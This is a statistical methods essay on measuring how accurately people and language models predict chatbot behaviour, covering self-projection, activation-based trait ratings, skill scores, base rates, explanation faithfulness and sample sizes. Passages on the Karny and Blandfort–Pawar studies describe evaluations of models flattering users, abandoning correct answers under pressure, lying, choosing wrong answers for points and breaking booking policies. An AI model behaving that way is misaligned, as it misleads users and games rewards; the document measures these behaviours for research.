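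Individual predictions were further off than the averages suggest. He and colleagues put all answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured each person's average distance from GPT-4o's choices. That distance was about 34 points among participants who seldom used AI, didn't think it makes decisions like people or better than people, and copied no text. Always picking the midpoint would have missed by about 20 points across the nine problems, although four of them were dictator games, where the midpoint is a better guess than it would be elsewhere. Frequent users of AI were no more accurate than other participants. Participants who had copied text were about 6 points closer, which fits the suspicion that some of them consulted a chatbot.

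### Predicting one's own choice

He and colleagues' other main finding doesn't depend on relative prediction accuracy. For each problem, they regressed participants' predictions on their own choices:

$$P_i=\alpha+\rho X_i+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is what participant $i$ chose and $P_i$ is what that participant predicted for GPT-4o. In the 100-token dictator game, $\rho$ is 0.347, so participants who gave 10 tokens more predicted, on average, that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 tokens more. In the prisoner's dilemma, people who cooperated predicted a cooperation rate 15 percentage points higher than people who defected did. All nine coefficients are positive, and each is more than four times its standard error. He et al. call this link between choices and predictions self-projection.

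The coefficient is zero for someone who always answers 50, and it averages zero for someone who guesses at random. Guessing can therefore hide self-projection, but it can't produce a false appearance of it.

Participants might have remembered their first answers and typed them again as predictions. The 200-token dictator game tests this, because nobody had played it before predicting it. People who had been generous in the other dictator games also expected GPT-4o to be generous in this one. Choices in the 100-token game accounted for 18% of the variation in these predictions, while choices in the two bets accounted for only 4% and 1%. If the effect came from a habit of typing large or small numbers, the bets would have accounted for nearly as much variation as the 100-token game, so most of it seems to come from attitudes to giving.

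A single choice is also a noisy measure of what someone prefers, which pulls the coefficients toward zero. He and colleagues corrected for this using answers to related problems, which raised the coefficients for the bets and dictator games from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55.

The coefficients show where people's disagreements about GPT-4o come from, but they don't prove that anyone reasoned badly. A participant who knows that chatbots learn from human writing, but little about how other people play dictator games, could sensibly treat her own choice as a clue to GPT-4o's.

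In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the average choices of other participants instead of a chatbot's. The coefficients ranged from 0.223 to 0.590. On average, the coefficient for the chatbot was 0.87 times the coefficient for people, so participants projected onto GPT-4o about as much as onto strangers, or slightly less.

The two groups gave very similar predictions, but those about people were far more accurate. In the beauty contest, the average prediction was 48.57 for the chatbot and 48.54 for people. In the 100-token dictator game, each group predicted about 4 tokens more than its own members had given. These predictions missed by 4 tokens for people and 17 for GPT-4o. In the prisoner's dilemma, predictions missed by 1 percentage point for people and 41 for GPT-4o. He and colleagues suggest that humans may, for now, be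 better at predicting other humans. The gap in accuracy needn't reflect any special insight into people, though, because much the same predictions were nearly right about them and badly wrong about GPT-4o. The similarity of predictions across the two experiments is better evidence of anthropomorphic projection than the accuracy measure is, because it shows directly that people expect roughly the same from a chatbot as from one another.

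Participants also didn't know which chatbot they were predicting, and the chatbots differed widely. In the 100-token dictator game, Gemini-1.5-Flash gave nothing, GPT-4o-mini gave 31 tokens, GPT-4o gave 49 and Gemini-1.5-Pro gave 89. No single prediction could be right for all of them, and the average prediction of 32 was almost exactly right for GPT-4o-mini.

### Ratings without a common unit

Forecasters and researchers can count tokens in the same unit, but a trait such as empathy has no natural unit. In *Neural Transparency*, a November 2025 study by Karny and colleagues, 80 people rated chatbots they had designed. Each of the eight rating scales ran from 0 to 10, with opposite traits at the ends. On one scale, 0 meant sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and 10 meant honesty. The researchers then converted the ratings to the range of the scores they had calculated from the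 model's internal activations.

A recorded score of 1 meant that the participant's prompt activated the trait as strongly as the most extreme prompts that another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, had written for that purpose. The procedure did not include telling participants about those prompts, so a participant whose rating differed from the recorded score hadn't necessarily misjudged how strongly the prompt activated the trait. They may have been using a different scale. Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

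*Neural Transparency* reports that participants misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The researchers split each of eight scales into its two ends, making 16 traits, and dropped toxicity because no prompt activated it. The 11 errors therefore come from only eight ratings per person, and three of the scales count twice. For instance, participants who overestimated how funny their chatbot was also underestimated how serious it was, because a single rating covered both traits.

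The test behind this result compares average ratings with average scores, so it mostly detects differences in scale. Someone who gave every chatbot the average score for each trait would pass it perfectly without distinguishing one prompt from another. But participants' predictions correlated positively with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. Participants were fairly good at telling which prompts would produce more of a trait, which is what a chatbot designer most needs to know.

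The mean squared error between forecasts and recorded scores splits into parts that separate the two questions:

$$\text{MSE}=(\bar{P}-\bar{Y})^2+(s_P-s_Y)^2+2s_Ps_Y(1-\kappa)$$

Here $\bar{P}$ and $\bar{Y}$ are the averages of the forecasts and scores, $s_P$ and $s_Y$ are their standard deviations, and $\kappa$ is the correlation between forecasts and scores. The first two terms can come entirely from mismatched scales. Suppose the scores average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a forecaster always predicts exactly twice the score. Her forecasts correlate perfectly with the scores, but her mean squared error is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. Someone who knows nothing about any particular chatbot and predicts 0.3 every time has an error of 0.01.

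Karny and colleagues acknowledge part of the difficulty. They note that the scales had only five steps at each end, which may have made the predictions look more extreme, and that people may be better calibrated than the study suggests.

### Drift over a conversation

The follow-up study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, May 2026, since revised), uses finer scales and measures how a chatbot changes as people talk to it. In the study, 246 people on Prolific each had two ten-minute conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers wrote the system prompts, one for a helpful assistant and the other for a bold character willing to play roles. For each conversation, participants read the prompt, rated six traits from −10 to +10, chatted, and rated the traits again. They received $7 regardless of their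 answers.

The researchers divided the ratings by 10 and compared them with activation scores between −1 and 1. Each person's error was the square root of the mean squared difference across the six traits. In the first conversation, before anyone had seen the scores, the average error ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the system prompt and whether the comparison used the initial, average or final score.

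These errors look very large on a scale two units long, and judging them requires a comparison with the error from a constant guess. The paper doesn't report the average score for each trait, so readers can't calculate that error exactly. Someone who always answered 0 would have an error equal to the typical size of the scores. If the scores were spread evenly from −1 to 1, that would be about 0.57, the same as the best human result. It would be lower if scores were usually moderate, as one might expect because the ends of the scale come from messages written to push each trait to its limit. Participants may therefore have done worse than someone who left every slider in the middle, which anyone could check using the public data.

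The predictions made before chatting also cover very few items. The study had 246 people, but everyone with the same system prompt predicted the same six initial scores, so there were only 12 scores to predict in total. One badly scaled trait could raise the whole average.

In the second conversation, some participants saw a chart of the scores, either fixed at the start or updated after every message. Both groups' predictions were closer to the scores than those of participants without a chart, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the updated chart helped more than the fixed one. Karny and colleagues argue that people couldn't just read the answer off the chart, because they had to judge the whole conversation. But the chart also showed them where zero was and how large the scores tended to be. A researcher could test whether people learned anything else from it by giving the comparison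 group charts from other conversations, which would show the scale without revealing the scores to be predicted.

The paper gives an average error of 0.33 for the participants who saw charts, about half the error in the first conversation. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures, because an improvement that large doesn't fit a difference of a third of a standard deviation. Since 0.33 is roughly the square of 0.57, it may be a mean squared error reported without taking the square root.

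### Whether an activation is an output

One participant in the drift study asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on getting work as an audiobook narrator. The participant called it "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The activation score for empathy was negative after every message and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues therefore count this as a severe error, although they write that the replies read as supportive on the surface. In the ordinary sense of "empathetic", the participant described the output correctly.

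Karny and colleagues computed each score from activations at the last token of the user's message, before the chatbot wrote its reply, so the scores don't measure its output. Those activations can help predict the reply, as can many other things, but the study would still have to show how well they do. The researchers did check that the scores rose with the level of a trait specified in a system prompt, and the fit was close for all six traits. Three people also confirmed that the prompts expressed roughly the intended levels. But these checks used prompts written to display a trait, so they don't show that someone reading an ordinary conversation would agree with the score. The score for another participant's chatbot swung from slightly empathetic to strongly unempathetic when the conversation turned to retirement savings, which may reflect the topic more than the chatbot's manner.

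A difference between the scores and the chatbot's replies could also explain why errors grew after people had talked to it. With the assistant prompt, the average error against the initial scores rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing outputs didn't help users understand the model. But if the replies differ from the scores, people who pay attention to the replies will move their predictions away from the scores.

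Karny and colleagues look inside the model because a chatbot might flatter a user at the expense of the facts in a way that a measure based on its text would miss. This is a good reason to study activations, and it is reasonable to test whether people can predict them. Such a study should report its result as accuracy in predicting an internal measurement. A poor score wouldn't show that people can't foresee how a chatbot will behave.

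To test forecasts of behavior, the researcher could have several people rate the replies without seeing the prompt or the forecasts, and use their average rating as the outcome. Forecasters would predict that average on the same scale, after seeing a few sample replies with their ratings. The researcher could then treat the activation scores as a competing forecast of the same ratings.

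## Comparing forecasters with base rates and simple rules

The refund shop's forecasters predicted 89.5% of the chatbot's decisions correctly, but anyone who always said "approve" would have been right 80% of the time without reading a single request. A skill score expresses their lead as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{skill}=\frac{A-A_{\text{rule}}}{1-A_{\text{rule}}}$$

Here $A$ is the forecasters' accuracy and $A_{\text{rule}}$ is the simple rule's. The forecasters' skill score is (0.895 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.475. They make 105 mistakes and "always approve" makes 200, so they make 47.5% fewer mistakes than the rule. A score of 0 would mean they were as accurate as the rule, and a negative score would mean they were less accurate.

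For the Brier score, where 0 is perfect, the formula becomes $1-B/B_{\text{rule}}$. The clerk who gave probabilities scored 0.1395, and always saying 80% scores 0.16, so her skill is 0.13. If the other forecasters' yes/no answers count as probabilities of 1 and 0, their Brier score is 0.105 and their skill is 0.34, compared with 0.475 when skill is calculated from accuracy. A report that gives a skill score should therefore state both the scoring rule and the simple rule used.

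The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If the chatbot's random variation limits expected accuracy to 97%, as in the earlier example, the forecasters achieved 56% (0.095/0.17) of the improvement anyone could expect.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a related score to compare programs that predict which questions a language model will get right. The paper points out that a model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so predictability alone is a poor reason to choose a model.

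### When the simple rule is nearly perfect

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answers 96% of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond, or about 190 right and 8 wrong. Always predicting that the model will be right is now very hard to beat on such items, and the skill score becomes unstable. A forecaster who makes two more correct predictions than this rule has a skill of 0.25, while two fewer gives −0.25.

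Accuracy can also hide a forecaster's insight here. Suppose she predicts failure on ten questions, and the model fails on five of them. Her five correct predictions of failure are offset by five false alarms, so she is no more accurate than the rule and her skill is zero. Yet she found five of the eight failures, while ten random picks would usually have found none or one. If she had instead given those ten questions a 50% chance of success and the others 98%, her Brier skill would be 0.29.

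Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a more practical measure: how many questions a user can give the model while keeping its error rate within a set limit, after putting aside those with the lowest predicted chance of success. With a limit of 2%, a user of this forecaster could give the model 188 of the 198 questions, and it would get three wrong. A user who knows only the model's 96% average can't tell which questions to hold back, and so can't get the error rate below 4%.

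### Six rules to report

Constant forecasts have sometimes beaten people's predictions. In Carlini's game, always saying 50% had a lower log loss than the average player. In He and colleagues' study, always picking the middle of the scale came closer to GPT-4o's choices than participants typically did. Other simple rules use a little information about each item.

| Simple rule | What it predicts | When to report it |
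|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The more common outcome, or its frequency | Always |
| Forecaster's own answer | What the forecaster would answer or choose | When people may project themselves onto the model |
| Correct answer | The answer key | When the questions have right answers |
| Model's previous answer | No change | When forecasters see an earlier answer |
| Human difficulty | Success where most people succeed | When there are data on how people do |
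| Other models | The average result of other models on the item | When the researcher can run other models |

Researchers should score every rule on the same items, weights and recorded outcomes as the forecasters. They should also choose the main rule in advance, because the best of six rules on a particular set of items is partly lucky. The base rate should come from separate items if possible, because nobody knew the base rate of the test items when the forecasts were made.

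To test for projection, researchers can compare forecasters' predictions with a simple rule that the model will answer as the forecaster would. In the study by He and colleagues, participants predicted the chatbot's choices little better than if they had just given their own, because their predictions were, on average, close to their own choices.

The correct-answer rule scores the same as the model. In the earlier example, Ann followed this rule and scored 80%. Ben scored 82%, so his skill relative to the rule is only 0.10.

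For studies of follow-up questions, the obvious rule is to predict that the model will repeat its previous answer. In Hong and Roth's automatic evaluation, GPT-4's answer stayed the same after about 54% of follow-ups on average, so the rule would have been right that often. Their volunteers scored 61.4% without explanations, which gives a skill of about 0.16 relative to the rule. The automatic evaluation used a larger set of questions than the volunteers saw, so the rule's accuracy on the volunteers' questions could be somewhat higher or lower. On follow-ups that overturned an assumption, the volunteers scored 36%, well below the rule's 47%.

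### Balanced sets punish people who know the base rate

Researchers sometimes choose items so that both outcomes occur equally often, which means that always predicting the same outcome is right only 50% of the time. This can make a good forecaster look incompetent, even though it seems to make the test fairer.

Suppose the shop's researcher takes all 200 refused requests and a random 200 of the 800 approved ones. The clerk gives each request the same probability as before.

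| Clerk's forecast | Share approved, all requests | Share approved, balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% |

Her Brier score rises from 0.140 to 0.267, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. She now appears to expect far too many approvals, although she knows the chatbot as well as she did before. Her AUC, which doesn't depend on the base rate, is still 0.725.

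If she knew that half of the requests were approvals, she could adjust. The rule is to convert each probability to odds and multiply by the ratio of the two base rates' odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{\text{odds in the item set}}{\text{odds in the population}}$$

The shop approves four requests for every one it refuses, but the balanced set has one approval for every refusal, so she should divide her odds of approval by four. Her 95% (odds of 19 to 1) becomes 83%, her 80% becomes 50%, and her 40% becomes 14%. These adjusted forecasts give her a Brier score of 0.214 on the balanced set and a skill of 0.15.

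Few people would do this in their heads, so researchers who balance a set should at least tell forecasters its base rate. Alternatively, they can count each approval four times in the analysis, which restores the shop's real mix. The instructions must then ask forecasters for their probabilities on ordinary requests. Researchers shouldn't mix the two methods, because a clerk who has adjusted her forecasts to the balanced set will look wrong on the weighted one.

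If the sample is representative, whether to tell forecasters the base rate depends on what the study measures. A study of what customers expect from a refund chatbot shouldn't reveal the rate, because customers usually don't know how often the chatbot approves refunds. A study of how well people can tell which requests will be approved should reveal it, so that a wrong idea of the average doesn't obscure that ability. Telling a random half of the forecasters would answer both questions.

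How forecasters are told the base rate can also affect their predictions. If they hear that the model approved exactly 100 of 200 requests, they may keep count and say "refuse" near the end because they have already predicted 100 approvals. It is safer to draw the items so that each has an even chance of being an approval, and to tell forecasters that.

### Do explanations beat a simple rule?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a skill score for explanations, which they call normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

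$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

The comparison here is the same forecaster without the explanation, and the score is the share of that forecaster's errors that the explanation removes.

They turned records from seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. One dataset consists of moral dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. For each question, they found another record that differed in only a feature or two, such as the patient's age. This gave 1,000 pairs per dataset, or 7,000 in all. Using real records avoids the odd questions that language models produce when asked to invent variants.

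The 18 target models, all from 2025, gave one output per question. Five other models then predicted each target's answer to the second question of each pair. They saw both questions and the target's first answer, and made one prediction without the target's explanation and one with it. The table shows five of the targets.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | "Highly misleading" explanations |
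|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations helped on average for all 18 targets, with an NSG between 11% and 37%, but the benefit varied widely by subject. NSG was 43% on the diabetes questions and 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from six of the targets made predictions clearly worse.

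It is a careful study, but the predictors without explanations were a weak comparison. When the target's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations correct the predictors' errors. But always predicting "no change" avoids this kind of error without any explanation, so part of the gain may come from predictors choosing "no change" more often.

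The danger is clearest with the smallest target, Qwen 3 0.6B, which almost always chose the same one of the two answers, whatever the question. A forecaster who always named that answer would probably have beaten the 69.5% that the predictors reached with explanations.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same first answer. For the three best models of each family, the replacements produced 88% to 95% of the gain from the model's own explanations. The remaining difference, 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG, was statistically significant in all five families, and they argue that it reflects knowledge a model has only of itself. They may be right, but most of the gain came from information that any capable model could have written about the question.

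Between 5% and 15% of explanations count as "highly misleading", which means that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. The definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may have failed to help without misleading anyone. Others may have accurately described a model that then happened to give its less common answer.

To see how much this variation mattered, Mayne and colleagues ran two target models repeatedly. Someone who always predicted the most common answer would score an NSG of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured values were 36% and 35%, so explanations produced a little under half of the attainable gain for Qwen and well under half for Gemma.

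All five predictors were language models. Hong and Roth showed that explanations can help a model far more than they help people, so an NSG of 35% does not measure the benefit to a human reader. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations, and the other three gained 11 or 12.

### Judging a model by what people find hard

People often predict whether a model will get a question right by judging how hard the question is. Two studies of older models reached different conclusions about whether this works.

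Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open BLOOM families. They used five sets of questions, covering addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical text editing, each with 15 prompt wordings. For most sets, they estimated difficulty from a measurable feature, such as the number of digits to carry in a sum, and checked it against what people said they would find hard. Models made more errors on harder questions in nearly every case.

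But no LLaMA model got even 60% of the easiest questions right in any of the sets, after correcting for guessing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. A forecaster who relied on difficulty would have ranked the questions fairly well but would not have expected the failures on easy ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found almost no relation between how difficult a problem was for people, measured as the share who got it wrong, and whether ChatGPT 3.5 got it wrong. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren. ChatGPT got 82% right, while people recruited online got 67%.

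Paid participants then predicted whether ChatGPT (911 people) or a randomly chosen person (222 people) would solve a problem. For each additional percentage point of difficulty, the chance of success they gave fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. As they would with a person, they lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one. Data collection was planned for December 2023, according to the experiment's registration, *Human learning about AI performance* (Raux, 2023).

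ChatGPT's own results had a slope of −0.001, with a standard error of 0.001. With 414 problems, a standard error that small makes sense only if the slope is the change in success rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, per percentage point of difficulty. In the units used for people's beliefs, the slope is about −0.1, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.3 to +0.1. People probably relied on difficulty too much, but there were too few problems to rule out a true slope nearly as steep as the one they assumed.

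A second experiment shows how the habit can lower the success rate. Participants made 60 choices between a person and the AI on two color-coded kinds of problem. People solved 78% of the easy kind and 23% of the hard kind, while the AI solved 66% of each. Anyone who kept a tally for each color would have given the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, for an average of 72%. Giving everything to the AI yields 66%, but 34% of the 59 participants who saw an AI with a name and a chatty manner ended up doing so, compared with 15% of the 58 who saw it as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux picked these success rates to make over-reliance likely, so the 34% doesn't estimate how common the mistake is elsewhere.

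The two studies' results on difficulty may differ because of the items they used. Zhou and colleagues included sums of up to 100 digits and geography questions about cities ranging from famous to obscure. Nearly any measure of difficulty will predict errors over such a wide range. School test problems vary much less in difficulty, so other features of a question can matter more. A researcher who wants to use human difficulty as a simple rule should therefore measure how well it predicts errors on the study's own items.

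All of these models are long out of date. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues show similar failures on easy questions by o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models. They call the examples anecdotal, and hand-picked failures can't show whether difficulty had become a better or worse predictor of failure.

### Other models as a guide

A question that is hard for people may be easy for a language model, but what is hard for one model is often hard for others. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well one model's behavior can be predicted from that of others. Between June and August 2026, they queried 12 model configurations: six small and medium-sized models, and three leading models run both with and without reasoning (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro).

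The nine evaluations included tests of knowledge, giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules. Here an item is a group of situations and the outcome is a rate. In one evaluation, the researchers asked the model 20 questions in each of many academic subjects and told it that it was wrong whenever it answered correctly. The outcome was how often it abandoned its correct answers in each subject. The researchers scored each forecast by its linear correlation with the measured rates across subjects. The table gives averages over all models and evaluations.

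| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Model's report about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| Model's report about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
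| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

In the last two rows, the 0.35 is from averaging the other models' predictions of their own behavior, and the 0.53 is from averaging what those models actually did. Both averages predicted a model's behavior better than its own statements did. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error, so asking a model about itself gave no detectable advantage over asking it about AI in general.

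Other models' behavior was a strong predictor of which subjects a model knew well (correlation 0.83) and where it would choose a wrong answer to earn more points (0.89). The correlation was −0.09 for breaking an airline's booking policy. That figure is very imprecise because the evaluation had only seven test items, but models did seem to differ more there. Predicting a model's behavior from that of other models therefore works best for behavior that models share, and is likely to help little in a study of one model's peculiarities.

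Correlation doesn't show whether forecasts are too high or too low overall. A study of probability forecasts should therefore adjust the other models' average to the target model's base rate, using separate items, and then calculate a Brier skill score.

Blandfort and Pawar use other models' behavior to separate what models share from what is particular to one of them, rather than to set a minimum score for self-reports. A forecaster can score below the rule and still have information that the rule misses. After they allowed for the other models' behavior, a model's predictions about itself from the exact questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with its behavior (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20).

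The same check would suit human forecasters. The shop's researcher could give the 1,000 requests and the refund policy to three other models, then test whether combining the clerk's forecasts with the models' average predicts better than the average alone. The clerk has the best chance of adding something on requests where the shop's chatbot decides differently from the other models, because she has information they lack from watching it for a month.

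## How many items, forecasters and runs are enough

The refund shop's forecasters beat "always approve" by 9.5 points on all 1,000 requests. On a sample of 28 requests, a lead of that size could easily be luck. A study samples items from a population, forecasters from the people it is meant to describe, and runs from all the outputs the model might have given. Each sample adds error, and a large sample of one kind doesn't reduce the error from a small sample of another.

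### Where the error comes from

Suppose $F$ forecasters all predict the same $N$ items, and the researcher scores them against the same $n$ runs per item. The variance of their average accuracy is approximately

$$\text{Var}(\hat{A})\approx\frac{\sigma_I^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_F^2}{F}+\frac{\sigma_{IF}^2}{NF}+\frac{\sigma_R^2}{Nn}$$

Here $\sigma_I^2$ measures how much items differ in how easy they are to predict, and $\sigma_F^2$ measures how much forecasters differ in skill. The interaction, $\sigma_{IF}^2$, reflects that particular people do well on particular items, and it also includes forecasters' lapses. The last term is the model's run noise, which more forecasters don't reduce because one unusual reply can make most of them wrong at once. The square root of the sum is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average.

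The table uses invented values for forecasters who are right 80% of the time: 0.04 for items, 0.005 for forecasters, 0.10 for the interaction and 0.015 for runs.

| Forecasters | Items each predicts | Different items in all | Runs per item | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 28 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 28 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 28 | 28 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 280 | 280 | 1 | 1.6 |
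| 100 | 28 | 2,800 | 1 | 1.0 |

Recruiting a hundred times as many forecasters lowers the standard error by a tenth of a point. Carlini's game has 28 questions, so adding thousands of players would not change its item term. He also picked the questions by hand, while the formula assumes a random draw, so the formula can't show how far his averages are from those for any wider set of questions.

The item term is zero if the claim covers only the items in the study. The shop's forecasters predicted all 1,000 requests, so their 89.5% accuracy has no item error for that set. Item error applies again if the manager uses that figure to predict accuracy on next month's requests.

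### Treating items as a sample

The psychologist Herbert Clark made this point in 1973 about experiments with words. Researchers would try a few words on many people, test whether the result held across people, and then draw conclusions about words in general. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignore the sampling of either people or words produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, for example 50% instead of 5%.

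*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), by Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny, found that psychologists still seldom accounted for the fact that their items were only a sample of those they could have used. Their 2017 review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, calculates power, the chance that a study detects a difference that exists. With a fixed set of items, adding participants raises power only up to a limit, which can be far below 100% if the items are few or very different from one another. The review cites one field in which the average study had 80 participants and only 12 items.

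If items and people vary about equally, a good rule of thumb is to enlarge whichever sample is smaller. Going from 10 items to 20 will usually help more than going from 300 people to 310.

They also show that a study gains power if each participant gets different items. Thirty people who give 15 responses each cover only 15 items if they all see the same ones, but 450 if no two people share an item. In the last row of the table, this cuts the standard error from 4.5 points to 1.0, even though the 100 forecasters make no more predictions than in the first row. New items are often easy to produce in studies of language models, so this is usually the most efficient way to gain power. Some overlap is still useful, because with only one forecaster per item the researcher can't tell a hard item from a careless forecaster.

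### Items that belong together

Items often come in groups. A benchmark may include a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured how this grouping affects the standard errors of Anthropic models' scores. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the passages. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On a set of 250 math problems, each in ten languages, allowing for the grouping nearly doubled the standard error.

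The correction adds up the products of the errors within each group. If $c_i$ is the accuracy on item $i$ and $\bar{c}$ the overall average, then

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i\in g}(c_i-\bar{c})\Big)^2}$$

where $g$ runs over the groups. If items in a group tend to be right or wrong together, the inner sums are large and so is the standard error. Miller worked with models' scores, but the same formula applies to forecasters' accuracy on each item. It allows for groups of items only, so the forecaster term has to come from elsewhere.

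### Telling 0.7 from 0.6

Suppose the chatbot approves each request in a set with probability 0.7. One forecaster always says 0.7 and another always says 0.6. How many items does it take to show that the first is better?

Let $\bar{y}$ be the share of approvals among an item's runs. The second forecaster's squared error minus the first's is

$$(0.6-\bar{y})^2-(0.7-\bar{y})^2=0.2\,\bar{y}-0.13$$

which averages 0.01. With one run per item, its variance is 0.2² × 0.21 = 0.0084, so the noise on a single item (a standard deviation of 0.09) is nine times the difference the researcher is looking for.

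Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models. Adapted to two forecasters whom the researcher scores against the same runs, it becomes

$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\omega^2+\sigma^2/n)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the average difference between the two scores, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that difference across runs of the same item, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of its expected value across items. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and 80% power. With $\delta$ = 0.01, $\sigma^2$ = 0.0084 and $\omega^2$ = 0, the study needs about 660 items with one run each, or about 66 with ten runs each. The total number of runs is the same, but the forecasters make a tenth as many predictions in the second design.

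This saving depends on the assumption that all items share one $p$. If $p$ instead averages 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.2 between items, the study still needs 660 items with one run each, but with ten runs each it needs about 180 instead of 66. If the chatbot always approved 70% of the requests and always refused the rest, the study would need 660 items even with ten runs each.

A researcher can rerun a language model in seconds, but world events such as elections happen only once, so forecasters can't repeat them to find out whether 70% was a good forecast. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give this as the reason it takes so many questions to distinguish a 70% forecast from a 60% one. Their system generated 1,499 questions automatically, but they then had to wait months for the answers.

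### Dividing a budget between items and runs

More runs per item reduce only the last term of the variance. Miller gives an example in which a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the model's average score by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

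Whether a run or a new item is the better purchase depends on their prices. If an item costs $k_I$ to prepare and have predicted, and a run costs $k_R$, the best number of runs per item is

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_I^2}\cdot\frac{k_I}{k_R}}$$

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates the ratio of the two variances at 0.28 for models' scores on programming problems, which makes the best number of runs per problem 0.53 times the square root of the price ratio. If new problems were free, one run each would be best.

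In a study with human forecasters, every item costs money because the researcher has to pay people to predict it. Suppose an item costs $5, a run costs 5 cents, and the variances are those in the table above. The formula then gives six runs per item. A budget of $1,000 buys 188 items at six runs each, and the item and run terms together give a standard error of 1.5 points. The same budget buys 198 items with one run each or 133 items with 50 runs each, and the standard error is 1.7 points in both cases. The number of runs per item makes little difference as long as the researcher avoids the extremes.

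A study needs at least two runs on some items, because one run per item can't separate run noise from differences between items. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a pilot with two or three runs on half of the problems estimated the share of variance due to differences between problems to within about 0.1 on average.

The researcher also doesn't need to repeat every item equally often. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that repeats only selected tasks and uses the disagreements between runs to work out the margin of error. On a set of programming problems, with 1,100 outputs for each of 16 model configurations, the method gave narrower intervals than uniform random sampling for 15 of the 16, by a median of 31%.

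### A gain of seven predictions

Hong and Roth's volunteers were right on 61.4% of items without explanations and 63.4% with them. The paper gives no standard errors, and the number of predictions is unclear. Fifty questions with seven follow-ups each make 350 items, but a caption gives 100 questions for each kind of follow-up, which would make 700.

The results are consistent with 350 predictions. With 50 predictions for each of the seven kinds, every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.02, and thirteen of the fourteen are. The exception, 0.47 for follow-ups written by GPT-4, is probably a misprint for 0.46, because 0.47 would make the average 0.636 instead of the published 0.634. The caption's 100 presumably counts both phases. On this reading, the volunteers got 215 of 350 predictions right without explanations and 222 with them, a gain of seven.

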